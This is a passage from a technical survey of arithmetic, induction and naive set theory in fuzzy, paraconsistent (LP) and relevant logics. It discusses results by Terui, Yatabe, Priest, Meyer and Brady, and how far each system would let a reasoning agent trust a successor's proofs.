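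Even without the induction rule, we can refute any particular stage by repeating lines 5 and 6. So a theory that proves line 4 proves that some stage holds of R, but also proves that stage 0 does not, that stage 1 does not, and so on. Yatabe concludes that the set theory is ω-inconsistent when its logic contains everything valid for real truth values between 0 and 1. No computable list of axioms generates that logic, so an agent could not adopt it as a formal theory anyway. It's unclear whether the axiomatic version is also ω-inconsistent. Its axioms allow truth values infinitesimally below 1, and the step from line 2 to line 3 requires N to be crisp, which we don't know without induction.

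### Is the theory consistent without induction?

Thoralf Skolem proposed Łukasiewicz logic for naive set theory in 1957. As White (1979) recounts in *The consistency of the axiom of comprehension in the infinite-valued predicate logic*, Skolem first showed that versions of Russell's paradox arise in every Łukasiewicz logic with finitely many values. Skolem conjectured that the infinitely valued logic would avoid them.

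The first results covered only some conditions. They used a form of comprehension on which, for any given sets x, there is a set y such that for all z

z ∈ y ↔ A(x, y, z).

Since A may mention y, this form also allows self-referential definitions. Terui compares the restrictions under which Skolem, C. C. Chang and Jens Erik Fenstad each proved consistency. Fenstad's proof is in *On the Consistency of the Axiom of Comprehension* (1964).

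| Result | Restriction on the condition A |
|---|---|
| Skolem, 1957 | no quantifiers, and no mention of y |
| Chang, 1963, first result | no parameters x |
| Chang, 1963, second result | if u is a bound variable, u ∈ v may occur only when v is u itself |
| Fenstad, 1964 | nothing of the form u ∈ z |

The last restriction excludes even Russell's condition, z ∉ z. Terui considers Skolem's system too weak and the last two somewhat artificial. Chang's first system is more natural, but it doesn't provide the self-referential sentences that come from sets of the form {x : A(x ∈ x)}.

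White then published a consistency proof for the whole theory. White introduced a system of natural deduction and argued that every proof in it can be rewritten into a normal form, which would imply consistency. Logicians accepted this for about thirty years, and Hájek treated consistency as known in a 2005 paper. In 2010 Terui found a gap in the argument, and later circulated a note about it. Terui calls the gap evident and reports that fuzzy logicians more or less accept that it exists. Hájek's theorem about the restricted induction rule therefore now has to assume that the set theory is consistent.

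Nobody has managed to repair White's proof, partly because Łukasiewicz logic has no proof system that works well with self-reference. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which worked for truth, is hard to apply to sets. Quantifiers over sets bring in infinitely many membership statements, whose values all have to be found together, so the cube of possible values has infinitely many dimensions. Versions of the theorem exist for infinitely many dimensions, but they still require continuity, and "for all" can destroy it. For example, if A has the value 1, n copies of A have the value 1 for every n. If A has any lower value, enough copies have the value 0. So "for every n, n copies of A hold" jumps from 0 to 1 when A becomes fully true.

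Terui avoids both difficulties by restricting the logic, not comprehension. Normally one may infer A(t) from "for all x, A(x)" for any term t. In the restricted system, t must be a variable or a closed term (a term with no free variables).

Suppose there were a proof of a contradiction. It would contain only finitely many closed terms. We can substitute these terms for the free variables in every possible way and interpret "for all x" as the minimum over the same terms. This leaves finitely many sentences to evaluate, and every function involved is continuous, so suitable values exist by Brouwer's theorem. An induction on the proof shows that each rule respects these values, so the proof can't end in a contradiction. Without the restriction, one could apply "for all x, A(x)" to the term {x}. The list of closed terms might then contain *a* but not {*a*}, and adding {*a*} would require adding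 {{*a*}}, and so on without end.

The restricted theory still has the recursion theorem for conditions with two variables, and it proves every true Σ₁ sentence of arithmetic. It can prove that 7, or any other particular number, has a next number, but it can't prove that every x has one. The usual proof starts from "the next number after x is the next number after x" and infers that some y is the next number after x. The restricted theory doesn't allow this inference, because the term "the next number after x" contains a variable and is not itself a variable. For the same reason, even an agent that had proved a law for all x could not apply it to n + 1 for an unspecified n, so adding induction would accomplish little. Terui's theorem also shows only that the theory is consistent, which doesn't guarantee that every Σ₁ sentence it proves is true.

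The full problem still appears to be open as of early December 2026. Terui says it is quite possible that the theory is inconsistent.

### Weaker fuzzy logics

Yatabe's proof uses specific laws of Łukasiewicz logic, so a weaker logic might allow more induction. The main candidate is MTL, whose laws are those that hold for every strong "and" on the interval from 0 to 1 that has a suitable conditional. IMTL adds the law that ¬¬A implies A. Both are weaker than Łukasiewicz logic, so if naive set theory is consistent in Łukasiewicz logic, it is also consistent in both of them. No independent consistency proof is known for MTL.

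Equations still obey contraction in MTL, but contraction no longer implies that they are crisp. The sets rₙ show only that an equation with a value strictly between 0 and 1 must have a higher value than rₙ ∉ rₙ for every n. In Łukasiewicz logic, the values of rₙ ∉ rₙ are ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, and no value below 1 is higher than all of them. Other MTL structures may have such a value, so it is an open question whether equations must be crisp in MTL. Most of Hájek's work on arithmetic assumes that they are, and it's unclear how much of it would hold without that assumption.

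Yatabe notes that the short proof needs both double negation and the law that moves "for some n" out of a conditional. MTL has neither in general, and IMTL has only double negation. The proof therefore doesn't show that induction is inconsistent in either logic, but nobody has shown that it is consistent. Logicians also don't know whether a truth predicate over MTL could have standard numbers. Restall's sentence rules this out in Łukasiewicz logic.

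### Crispness in constructive set theory

It's an open question whether Cantor–Łukasiewicz set theory can prove without induction that N is crisp. Yatabe adapted the argument about *fix* to show that the constructive theory based on FLew can't prove that N is crisp.

Yatabe's theorem does not prevent adding the induction rule to the constructive theory, because the theorem and the induction argument concern different definitions of crispness. On the first definition, which the theorem uses, N is crisp if everything either belongs to N or doesn't. On the second, which Hájek used, N is crisp if membership in N obeys contraction. Yatabe notes that the definitions agree in Łukasiewicz logic, but in FLew the first is stronger. Induction made N crisp in Hájek's theory, but in the constructive theory, induction for the formula "x ∈ N ⊗ x ∈ N" yields only the second kind of crispness. Contraction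 for membership in N is not obviously dangerous either, since equations in the same theory already obey it.

Some weaker forms of induction survive in contraction-free set theory. Terui's light induction and Petersen's rule Z are both consistent with naive comprehension, but the induction schema is not, by Ghosh's argument. An induction rule of intermediate strength applies to all formulas, including those that mention N, but allows no side assumptions in the proof of the step. Neither Ghosh's argument nor Yatabe's 2009 proof excludes this rule in the constructive theory.

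Such a rule would be useful for basic arithmetic. Yatabe points out that Hájek needed induction to prove that any two numbers have exactly one sum, and that it is still open whether naive set theory can prove this without induction. But the rule alone would not let an agent carry out the soundness argument. That argument uses the induction hypothesis twice at each detachment, so the agent would first have to prove that the hypothesis obeys contraction.

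## Arithmetic in a logic that accepts contradictions

Contraction-free and fuzzy logics give up some induction because keeping all of it would produce a contradiction. Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) accepts contradictions but does not let them imply every other statement. In *Metatheory and dialetheism*, Priest (2020) sees an attraction of this approach in letting a language discuss its own truth and validity without a separate metalanguage. An agent needs the same ability if its successor is to share its theory.

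### A conditional that does not detach

A sentence in LP is true only, false only, or both. Negation swaps truth and falsity, so it leaves "both" unchanged. "For all n, A(n)" is true if every instance is true, and false if at least one instance is false. A sentence *holds* if it is at least true, and an argument is valid if its conclusion holds whenever its premises do. The conditional A → B means "not A, or B":

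| A → B | B true | B both | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | false |
| **A both** | true | both | both |
| **A false** | true | true | true |

The entry for A both and B false is the case in which detachment fails. The most that A and A → B imply is

B ∨ (A ∧ ¬A),

or "either B holds, or A is contradictory". One can't always chain conditionals together either. If A is true, B is both and C is false, then A → B and B → C hold but A → C does not.

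### Truth over the standard numbers

In *What If?*, Priest (2017) explores, but does not endorse, using LP's own biconditional in the T-schema. This biconditional holds if its two sides are both true or both false, so it always holds when one side is both true and false. We can therefore make every instance of the T-schema hold, including those for the Liar and Curry sentences, by taking the standard numbers and letting T⟨A⟩ be both true and false for every sentence A. Arithmetical sentences keep their ordinary values, so the theory is not trivial and proves no new arithmetic.

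Priest calls this model completely implausible as an account of truth. In it, "0 = 1 is true" holds although 0 = 1 does not, so the T-schema alone doesn't let anyone infer A from "A is true". Someone who knows that all the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true can't infer any of them from that.

A better model starts the same way and then corrects T in stages. At each stage, T⟨A⟩ takes the value that A had at the stage before. These corrections only remove values, because making T more definite never makes another sentence less definite. The process therefore ends, possibly after infinitely many stages, and A and T⟨A⟩ then have the same value. "0 = 1 is true" becomes false and not true at the first correction, while the Liar stays both true and false throughout. Capture and release are valid rules in this model, and truth commutes with the connectives and quantifiers.

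The model also satisfies every induction axiom, including those that contain T. Suppose "for all n, A(n)" does not hold. Then there is a first number at which A is only false. If that number is 0, the premise A(0) is false. If it is n + 1, then A(n) holds and A(n+1) is false, so the induction step is false at n. Either way, the axiom has a false premise, so the axiom holds.

LP therefore allows the T-schema, compositional truth, full induction and standard numbers together, which Łukasiewicz logic cannot do. It remains unclear how much one can infer from them in LP.

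### An arithmetic with three numbers

Priest's *collapsing lemma* helps answer this, because it produces models small enough to check by hand. We sort the elements of any model into groups and treat each group as a single element. A basic statement about the groups is true if it is true of some choice of members, and false if it is false of some choice. The lemma states that every sentence that was true in the original model is still true and every sentence that was false is still false, though a sentence may become both.

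The proof starts with basic statements, for which the lemma is true by definition, and builds up to more complex ones. If ¬A was true before grouping, A was false, so after grouping A is still false and ¬A is still true. If some element satisfied A, its group now satisfies A. The other cases are similar. In arithmetic, replacing a number with another from its group must also leave the groups of its successor, sums and products unchanged.

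We can sort the standard numbers into three groups, {0}, {1} and {2, 3, 4, …}, and call the third group 2. The next number after 2 is then 2 itself, and no sum or product exceeds 2. The equation 2 = 2 is true, but also false because the group contains the different numbers 2 and 3. The equation 0 = 1 is still only false. By the lemma, every truth of ordinary arithmetic holds in this model, including all the Peano axioms.

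One of those axioms is that different numbers have different successors. For 1 and 2, this means "if 1 + 1 = 2 + 1, then 1 = 2". The "if" part is both true and false, and 1 = 2 is only false, so the conditional holds, but 1 = 2 doesn't follow from the conditional and its "if" part.

Induction behaves in the same way. Let A(n) be "n = 0 and 2 = 2".

| n | n = 0 | 2 = 2 | A(n) | A(n) → A(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
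| 0 | true | both | both | both |
| 1 | false | both | false | true |
| 2 | false | both | false | true |

A(0) holds, and so does A(n) → A(n+1) for every n. The induction axiom for A also holds, since its premises are both true and false. But "for all n, A(n)" is only false. The premises and the axiom together imply only that either A holds of every number or one of the premises is contradictory.

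Tedder (2014), in *Axioms for Finite Collapse Models of Arithmetic*, calls LP ill-suited to normal axiomatic reasoning for this reason.

A form of the induction rule survives. If A(0) holds, and one can derive A(n+1) from A(n) by valid inferences rather than just prove the conditional, then A holds of every standard number. The example above doesn't meet this requirement, because A(0) holds and A(1) doesn't. But deriving A(n+1) from A(n) usually requires axioms that are themselves conditionals, and modus ponens isn't valid for these.

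The three-number model also shows that a proof of "not A" in LP does not rule out A. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³, and by the lemma this holds in the model. But 2³ + 2³ = 2³ also holds there, since both sides equal 2. Similarly, "this search never succeeds" and "this search succeeds" can both hold.

*On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics* (Tedder, 2021) explains that the theory of a finite model of this kind (everything that holds in the model) is decidable, which would be convenient for an agent. The theory contains every truth of arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem does not apply because the theory is inconsistent. But an agent could not sensibly adopt it, because it also contains falsehoods about searches, so the agent might leave the button to a successor that never presses it.

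Priest (1997) classified all the finite models of this kind in *Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I*. Priest also conjectured that every LP model of the truths of arithmetic essentially comes from collapsing a classical model. Paris and Sirokofskich (2008) refuted this conjecture in *On LP-models of arithmetic*.

### Naive sets in LP

The argument for sets uses a model with two elements, a and b, in which every membership statement is both true and false and equality is classical. Comprehension holds because one side of each biconditional has both values. Extensionality, which makes contraction-free set theory trivial, also holds. The claim that a and b have the same members is both true and false, so "if a and b have the same members, then a = b" holds even though a = b is only false.

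Restall (1992) gave a simple general technique for building such models in *A Note on Naïve Set Theory in LP*. He used it to show that the theory is not trivial and to build models in which some axioms of standard set theory fail.

These models show how little naive comprehension proves in LP. *Expressive Limitations of Naïve Set Theory in LP and Minimally Inconsistent LP* (Thomas, 2014) shows that the theory can't prove the existence of sets that behave like singletons, ordered pairs or infinitely ascending linear orders. In the two-element model, for example, comprehension supplies a set for the condition "x = a", but b also belongs to that set. Because the theory can't prove that an infinite ascending order exists, it can't prove that anything behaves like the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is therefore inadequate for an agent, whether or not it keeps induction.

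*On the comprehension schema in LP⇒* (2013) uses a stronger conditional to build a model in which a set corresponds more closely to its definition. The paper's comprehension schema covers only conditions that don't contain the new conditional.

Priest accepts that the axioms alone seem inadequate as a basis for set theory, and proposes working with models instead. Collapsing can produce models that satisfy both naive comprehension and every theorem of standard set theory. If the universe of sets is like one of these models, Priest argues, mathematicians may go on using those theorems. But they can't assume that the standard axioms are true and not also false. The separation axiom, which picks out the members of a set that satisfy a given condition, must cover the condition "r ∈ r", where r is Russell's set, and Priest shows that this instance is both true and false.

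Libert, in *ZF and the Axiom of Choice in Some Paraconsistent Set Theories*, similarly extends any classical universe of sets to a paraconsistent one. Meadows objects in *Unpicking Priest's Bootstraps* that Priest's argument for recovering classical set theory by naive means is viciously circular. The proposal also seems of little use to an agent, because the agent would have to know that its universe is of the right kind, and the naive axioms don't imply that it is.

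### Assuming consistency

Priest's best-known remedy for the loss of detachment is to assume consistency by default. *Minimally inconsistent LP* uses only models of the premises with no more contradictions than necessary. A reasoner can then infer B from A and A → B, but must withdraw B on learning that ¬A also holds.

For naive set theory, this remedy makes matters worse. Thomas proved that in the main version of the logic, the theory's only minimally inconsistent model has a single element, so the theory implies that there is only one set. The reason is probably that a single element a allows only one contradictory membership statement, a ∈ a. Priest wrote in 2017 that nobody knew what the minimally inconsistent models were, but Thomas appears to have answered this in 2014. Thomas also found one other version of the logic with the same defect, and two that avoid it but have the same limitations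 as LP itself.

Priest originally claimed that the default assumption never makes a non-trivial theory trivial. Marcel Crabbé found a counterexample in 2011, and Priest suggested going back to plain LP whenever every minimally inconsistent model makes all sentences true. This doesn't help with set theory, because a ≠ a is false and not also true in the one-element model, so that model doesn't make all sentences true.

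Default reasoning would be awkward for an agent in any case. Priest regards all theorizing as fallible and doesn't mind withdrawing conclusions, but an agent that has built a successor on the basis of a conclusion can't undo that by withdrawing the conclusion. The agent also couldn't trust a proof even after checking every line, because the conclusion might fail once the agent considered more axioms.

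A different remedy is to add an operator ∘A, "A is consistent", which is just false when A is both true and false, and just true otherwise. B then follows from A, A → B and ∘A. The operator also makes classical negation definable. Omori (2015), in *Remarks on Naive Set Theory Based on LP*, challenges Priest's earlier view that naive set theory cannot tolerate classical negation. In slides from the same year, *Naive set theory based on dLP*, Omori adds the operator to Restall's theory and leaves comprehension unchanged.

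In *What If?*, Priest agrees that the operator is harmless as long as the T-schema and comprehension use LP's own biconditional. But a theory that contains it can't have both capture and release for all sentences. Let K be the sentence "'K is true' is only false", so that K holds exactly when T⟨K⟩ is only false. By capture and release, K also holds exactly when T⟨K⟩ holds. T⟨K⟩ would then hold exactly when it is only false, which is impossible. A theory can keep capture in full and restrict release to sentences without ∘. So an agent that can mark where detachment is safe can't also move freely between A and "A is true" for every sentence A.

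### The draft on paraconsistent tiling agents

*Paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft*, a forum post from April 2015, is the only attempt to apply LP to successor agents. It uses a version of Peano arithmetic in LP, called PA*, which proves its own T-schema and □φ(x) → φ(x) for every number x. As in the original tiling model, an agent takes action *a* when it proves a → G. The author argues that Löb's theorem must fail in PA*, because PA* satisfies the theorem's hypothesis for every sentence but does not prove every sentence.

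Löb's proof fails in LP because ordinary detachment is invalid for LP's own conditional. In the version of the proof given earlier, line 4 already detaches a conditional, lines 5, 7 and 8 chain conditionals, and lines 9 and 11 detach again. When a commenter asked which step fails, the author wasn't sure, and suggested that the law "(A and (A → B)) → B" might fail, or that the self-referential sentence in the proof might not exist once LP has a provability operator. But with LP's own conditional, the law is a classical tautology and so holds in LP, and the diagonal lemma still supplies self-referential sentences.

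The main objection in the discussion concerns contradictory proofs. PA* might prove both a → G and a → ¬G, and the agent would then take *a* even though it had also proved that *a* defeats the goal. The draft suggested that the agent could respond on "realizing the contradiction", but the commenter pointed out that nothing in the agent's design does any realizing. It simply acts when it finds a proof. The commenter considered a stricter condition for acting,

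(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G),

but suspected that it is hard to say "consistently" in a paraconsistent logic. The author replied that the condition might work, because it requires a → G to be only true, and then proposed it as a requirement for all paraconsistent agents.

The truth table supports the commenter. Suppose the agent takes *a*, so that "a" is true, and G is both true and false. Then a → G, a → ¬G, and the negation of a → ¬G are each both true and false. The whole condition therefore holds, so it doesn't exclude the case the author wanted it to exclude. The operator ∘ would exclude that case, but capture and release could then no longer be unrestricted.

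Another commenter asked for a class of sentences that are true of the standard numbers whenever PA* proves them, since the procrastination paradox shows that an agent can prove it will succeed and still not succeed. Nobody in the discussion answered. If PA* were only ordinary arithmetic with a truth predicate and LP's T-schema, Priest's models would show that every arithmetical sentence it proved was true, so the arithmetical sentences would be such a class. But then the truth predicate would not help the agent prove anything new about its actions.

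The author also thought that the T-schema could hold for the detachable conditionals of two related logics, RM3 and LP⊃. But the truth tables in Tedder's 2021 paper rule this out for RM3, and the same argument applies to LP⊃. In both logics, "if A then B" is true when A is just false (false and not also true), and just false when A holds and B is just false. The Curry sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" then has no possible value, because it would have to be just false if it held and true if it were just false. A detachable conditional for the T-schema has to be weaker than these, as in some relevant logics.

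### Can an agent use the T-schema if it can't detach?

Suppose a parent wants to rely on a successor's proof that action *b* achieves the goal. The argument would run as follows:

1. □′(b → G) → T⟨b → G⟩, because whatever the successor proves is true.
2. □′(b → G), because the successor acted on such a proof.
3. T⟨b → G⟩, from lines 1 and 2 by **detachment**.
4. b → G, from line 3 by **release**.

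Release is available in LP without ∘, so line 4 still follows even though the T-schema does not detach. The difficulty is at line 3, where, without detachment, the parent can conclude only that either *b* → G is true or the statement about the successor's proof is contradictory. Even after line 4, the parent would have to detach once more to get from *b* to G.

The natural repair is to let arithmetical sentences obey classical logic, which Priest's models over the standard numbers allow. Line 3 then follows, because statements about proofs are arithmetical. But Löb's theorem also holds again, at least when b → G is a statement about programs, because every sentence in its proof is then arithmetical. A parent that shares its successor's theory therefore faces the original obstacle at line 1.

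If arithmetic doesn't obey classical logic, a system can prove more about its own soundness, but it may also prove contradictions about proofs. Shapiro (2002), in *Incompleteness and Inconsistency*, examines a system, also called PA*, that combines Peano arithmetic with Priest's semantics and its own truth predicate. The system proves its own soundness and its own Gödel sentence, but it also both proves and refutes some purely arithmetical sentences of the simplest kind. Anyone who accepts it must accept that a certain number both is and is not the code of a derivation of the Gödel sentence. Shapiro calls this "a bitter pill" for believers in true contradictions. In practice, an agent using the system might verify a successor's proof and also prove that the successor had no such proof.

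## Relevant logics: induction in one system, self-reference in another

LP keeps every induction axiom, but an agent can do little with them because LP doesn't let it infer B from A and A → B. Relevant logics are also paraconsistent, but they allow this inference. In these logics, A → B requires a connection between A and B, so a contradiction doesn't imply unrelated sentences.

In classical arithmetic, "if 0 = 2 then 0 = 1" is true simply because 0 = 2 is false. Ferguson and Priest (2021), in *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic*, recount why the logician Robert Meyer rejected this conditional. If we identify 0 with 2, we get arithmetic modulo 2, in which 0 and 1 are still different numbers. So 0 = 2 gives no reason to conclude that 0 = 1. It does give a reason to conclude that 0 = 4, since adding 2 to both sides gives 2 = 4.

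### Peano arithmetic over R

The best-known relevant logic is R, which Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed. It has excluded middle, double negation, contraction and *permutation*, which turns A → (B → C) into B → (A → C). It lacks *weakening*, the step from B to A → B. In the 1970s Meyer combined Peano's axioms with R and called the result R#.

Meyer (2021), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, a typescript from that period, states induction as a rule and notes that the axiom schema would give the same theorems. Contraction makes the two equivalent. Let H be the conjunction of A(0) and "for every n, A(n) → A(n+1)". To prove H → A(n) for every n, we apply the rule to the whole formula H → A(n). It holds for 0 because A(0) is part of H. If H implies A(n), then, since H also implies A(n) → A(n+1), we get H → (H → A(n+1)). Contraction reduces this to H → A(n+1). R# therefore has induction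 in both forms, and we can detach the conclusion A(n) once we have proved H.

### A model with two numbers

Meyer proved that R# is not trivial by giving a model small enough to check by hand. Meyer and Mortensen (2021), in *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics*, a reprint of a 1984 paper, study it and its relatives. The model has only the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. As in LP, a sentence is true only, false only, or both. An equation is both if its two sides are equal modulo 2, and otherwise it is false only. Negation, "and" and "for all" work as they do in LP, but the conditional has a new table:

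| A → B | B true | B both | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | false | false |
| **A both** | true | both | false |
| **A false** | true | true | true |

In this model, if A and A → B both hold, so does B. The Peano axioms also hold. For example, 0 is the next number after 1, but 1 + 1 = 0 is both true and false, so the axiom that 0 is not the next number after anything still holds. The induction rule works because A(0) and A(0) → A(1) give A(1), and 0 and 1 are the only numbers. All theorems of R# therefore hold in the model. But 0 = 1 is only false, so R# doesn't prove it.

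The same construction works modulo any larger number. Any two different numbers a and b differ modulo some large enough number, so R# never proves a = b. Slaney (2024) points out in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* that no derivation in R# can give the same calculation two different results.

### Why Gödel's theorem still stands

Meyer announced that this proof "repeals Gödel's famous second theorem". The proof is elementary enough to carry out within R#, so R# can prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1, which Gödel's theorem seems to rule out.

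The explanation is that "consistent" can mean several things. Meyer lists seven, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Some sentence is unprovable.
2. 0 = 1 is unprovable.
3. No two different numbers are provably equal.
4. No two different polynomials are provably equal.
5. 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable.
6. No sentence is provable together with its negation.
7. Every provable sentence is true.

The first six are equivalent in classical arithmetic, where a single contradiction makes everything provable, but not in R#. The finite models establish the first four, but they can't establish the fifth, because 0 ≠ 0 holds in all of them. Meyer's *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* concludes that "Gödel still collects his dues", and Meyer concedes that the barriers to proving the sixth are the same in R# as in Peano arithmetic.

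The result lets a parent agent prove, by elementary means, that a successor using R# will never prove a false equation between particular numbers. But the parent could check such equations by calculation anyway. It needs to trust claims that some search succeeds, and the finite models don't help with those. For example, "Some number has 0 as its next number" is false of the ordinary numbers but holds in all of these models. R# doesn't prove this sentence, because every theorem of R# is also a theorem of Peano arithmetic when → is read classically. But an agent that relies on this fact is already trusting Peano arithmetic.

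### A theorem that R# misses

For about fifteen years it was unclear whether R# proves everything that Peano arithmetic does. According to Slaney it comes close, since for every theorem A of Peano arithmetic, R# proves "A, or 0 ≠ 0". Dropping "or 0 ≠ 0" requires a rule called γ, which infers B from A and "not A, or B". This is detachment for LP's conditional. R doesn't contain γ as a rule of inference, but whenever the premises of γ are theorems of R, the conclusion is a theorem too. Meyer hoped the same was true of R#.

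Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, showed that it isn't. Their example says that for every odd number m there is a number y such that y − z² never has a factor in common with m, whatever z is. For m = 3 we can take y = 2, because squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. Ferguson and Priest write the theorem out, with 2x + 1 for the odd number:

∀x ∃y ∀z ∃a ∃b ( a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1 ).

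The formula contains no negation and no conditional. Friedman and Meyer used the fact that R# proves such a formula only if it can do so without negation, and therefore without the axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number. The complex numbers satisfy the other axioms but not this formula, so R# does not prove it.

Induction holds for the complex numbers because any condition in the language of arithmetic is true of only finitely many complex numbers, or of all but finitely many. If a condition holds of 0, and of c + 1 whenever it holds of c, then it holds of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it can have only finitely many exceptions. But if c were an exception, then c − 1, c − 2 and so on would be too, which would make infinitely many exceptions. The condition therefore holds of every complex number.

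The formula itself fails in the complex numbers when x is −½, which makes 2x + 1 equal to 0. The formula then requires a y such that, for every z, some b satisfies b(y − z²) = 1. No such y exists, because every complex number has a square root, and when z is a square root of y the equation becomes 0 = 1.

R# therefore proves that either this formula holds or 0 ≠ 0, and it proves 0 = 0, but it doesn't prove the formula. The missing theorem is ordinary number theory, so the gap isn't limited to sentences that logicians construct to demonstrate it.

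### Two ways to recover the missing theorems

Adding the *ω-rule* to R# gives a system Meyer called R##. The rule infers "for every n, A(n)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. R## contains all of Peano arithmetic, γ holds for its theorems, and the finite models still satisfy it, so Peano arithmetic doesn't prove 0 = 1. Meyer and Mortensen note that this doesn't conflict with Gödel either, because the proof that R## contains Peano arithmetic uses methods that R# can't represent. No agent could reason in R##, since it would have to check infinitely many premises.

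Friedman and Meyer asked whether some system between R# and R## has a computable list of axioms and also allows γ. Slaney takes a different approach with a system called R♮, which adds to R# the axiom that if 0 is the next number after anything, then 0 = 1. This makes all false equations equivalent, so the sentences without variables, quantifiers or → have only six different meanings among them. Slaney uses this to show that γ holds for all formulas without →, which is enough to recover every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Whether γ holds for the rest of R♮ is an open question.

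This doesn't quite answer Friedman and Meyer's question. The new axiom fails modulo 2, where 0 = 2 holds and 0 = 1 doesn't, so R♮ is not a part of R##. The axiom also excludes every finite model except the one with a single number, in which 0 = 1 holds, so the elementary guarantee about equations is lost. This was to be expected, because any proof that R♮ doesn't prove 0 = 1 also shows that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

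Slaney's other reason for the new axiom was that R# doesn't extend properly to fractions. If 4/6 = 1 then 2/3 = 1, so 4 = 6 should imply 2 = 3. In R# it doesn't, again because of arithmetic modulo 2.

### Why R can't have naive truth

R has every rule that Curry's derivation uses, including contraction and detachment. Adding the T-schema or naive comprehension, stated with R's own biconditional, therefore makes R trivial. One could still add a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences only, but classical arithmetic allows that too and proves more.

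Deleting contraction from R is not enough, because permutation and excluded middle also lead to triviality. Write ⊥ for a sentence that implies everything and ⊤ for its negation, and let C be a sentence equivalent to ¬(C → ⊥) → ⊥. Then:

1. C → (¬(C → ⊥) → ⊥), by the choice of C.
2. ¬(C → ⊥) → (C → ⊥), from line 1 by **permutation**.
3. C → ⊥, from line 2 by **excluded middle**, since C → ⊥ follows from its own negation.
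4. C → (⊤ → ⊥), from line 3, because ⊥ implies everything.
5. ⊤ → (C → ⊥), from line 4 by **permutation**.
6. ¬(C → ⊥) → ⊥, from line 5 by contraposition.
7. C, from line 6 by the choice of C.
8. ⊥, from lines 3 and 7 by **detachment**.

*Routes to Triviality* (Rogerson and Restall 2004) describes an infinite class of other laws that are unrelated to contraction but still make naive class theory trivial.

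A logician who regards the Russell sentence as both true and false usually wants excluded middle, because it makes the sentence provable. Keeping excluded middle means giving up permutation, which leads to much weaker relevant logics such as DK. In DK one can chain A → B and B → C to get A → C, but one can't in general reorder the assumptions of a nested conditional.

### Brady's construction

Since the 1980s, Ross Brady has proved that several logics of this kind are compatible with naive comprehension. *Prospects for a Naïve Theory of Classes* (Field, Lederman and Øgaard 2014) gives a more accessible version of the proof. This version uses the values 0, ½ and 1 and has an inner and an outer process.

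The inner process holds the values of all conditionals fixed and determines which things belong to which sets. Every statement of the form a ∈ {x : A(x)} starts at ½ and then takes the value that A(a) had earlier. The values eventually stop changing, and then a ∈ {x : A(x)} and A(a) have the same value.

The outer process revises the conditionals. At the first stage, every conditional has the value 1. At each later stage, A → B keeps the value 1 only if A did not have a higher value than B at any earlier stage. A conditional that loses the value 1 never regains it, so this process also ends. A sentence holds in the model if it has the value 1 at the end.

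Detachment is valid because if a conditional still holds at the end, its antecedent's final value can't be higher than its consequent's. Naive comprehension holds because its two sides have the same value at every stage.

The Curry sentence C is equivalent to C → ⊥. At the first stage C → ⊥ has the value 1, so C does too. Because C has a higher value than ⊥ at that stage, C → ⊥ then permanently loses the value 1, and so does C. The conditional C → (C → ⊥) keeps the value 1 because its two sides always have the same value. Contraction therefore fails, since it infers C → ⊥ from C → (C → ⊥), and Curry's argument stops at that step.

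In this version, excluded middle fails for some sentences. In a 1989 paper, Brady gave conditionals the initial value ½ and counted sentences with value ½ or 1 as holding. The resulting logic keeps excluded middle and has a rule for inferring ¬(A → B) from A and ¬B.

Both versions also satisfy a modest form of extensionality. If two sets provably have the same members, we can substitute either for the other. Grishin's collapse doesn't apply here because it depends on permutation.

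### Numbers and induction from naive sets

Zach Weber has used a weak relevant logic to develop mathematics from naive comprehension. Oddsson's *Paraconsistent Set Theory* (2018) summarizes a 2010 paper in which Weber treats transfinite numbers axiomatically. In *Transfinite Cardinals in Paraconsistent Set Theory* (2012), Weber goes on to cardinal numbers and proves the axiom of choice. According to a review of the 2012 paper, it also proves transfinite induction. Recursive definitions are as easy here as in contraction-free set theory, a point Weber develops elsewhere.

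Weber describes the theory of cardinals as non-trivial. Brady's proofs partly support this, but they cover only comprehension, the extensionality rule and particular logics, so any further principle about sets or identity needs its own proof of non-triviality. The 2010 system shows why this matters, because a critic derived from it that everything differs from itself. This doesn't make the system trivial, since a paraconsistent theory can prove this and also prove that everything is identical to itself, without proving every statement. But a proof in the 2010 system that two numbers differ doesn't show that they aren't the same number. An agent relies on proofs that numbers differ whenever it checks that a calculation did not give some other result.

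Induction is difficult to obtain in these logics, even though comprehension applies to every condition. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 0 and the next number after each of its members. Defining the numbers as whatever belongs to every inductive set α gives

x ∈ N → (α is inductive → x ∈ α).

Suppose we have proved that α is inductive. To get from x ∈ N → (α is inductive → x ∈ α) to x ∈ N → x ∈ α, we need the rule that infers A → C from A → (B → C) and B. Field and colleagues cite a theorem of Øgaard's that this rule alone makes naive class theory trivial, given extensionality. Without the rule, if we have also proved that a particular term *t* is a number, we can still detach twice to conclude that *t* belongs to α. But this doesn't give a conditional about all numbers.

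It is also hard to prove that the successor of a number is a number. As in the set theory based on FLew, the obvious proof twice uses the assumption that α is inductive. Weber proves more by using more careful definitions and rules. But Istre and McKubre-Jordens (2019), in *The Difficulties in Using Weak Relevant Logics for Naive Set Theory*, attribute persistent problems in quantified DK to the restrictive conditional and its interaction with sets.

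Brady instead added axioms for arithmetic directly to a relevant logic weaker than R. According to Ferguson and Priest, Brady showed that this arithmetic can consistently represent all general recursive functions, the functions a computer program can compute. This is enough for an agent to describe programs and follow their steps. Proving general laws about programs is harder, again because the conditional is weak.

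### How much extensionality is possible?

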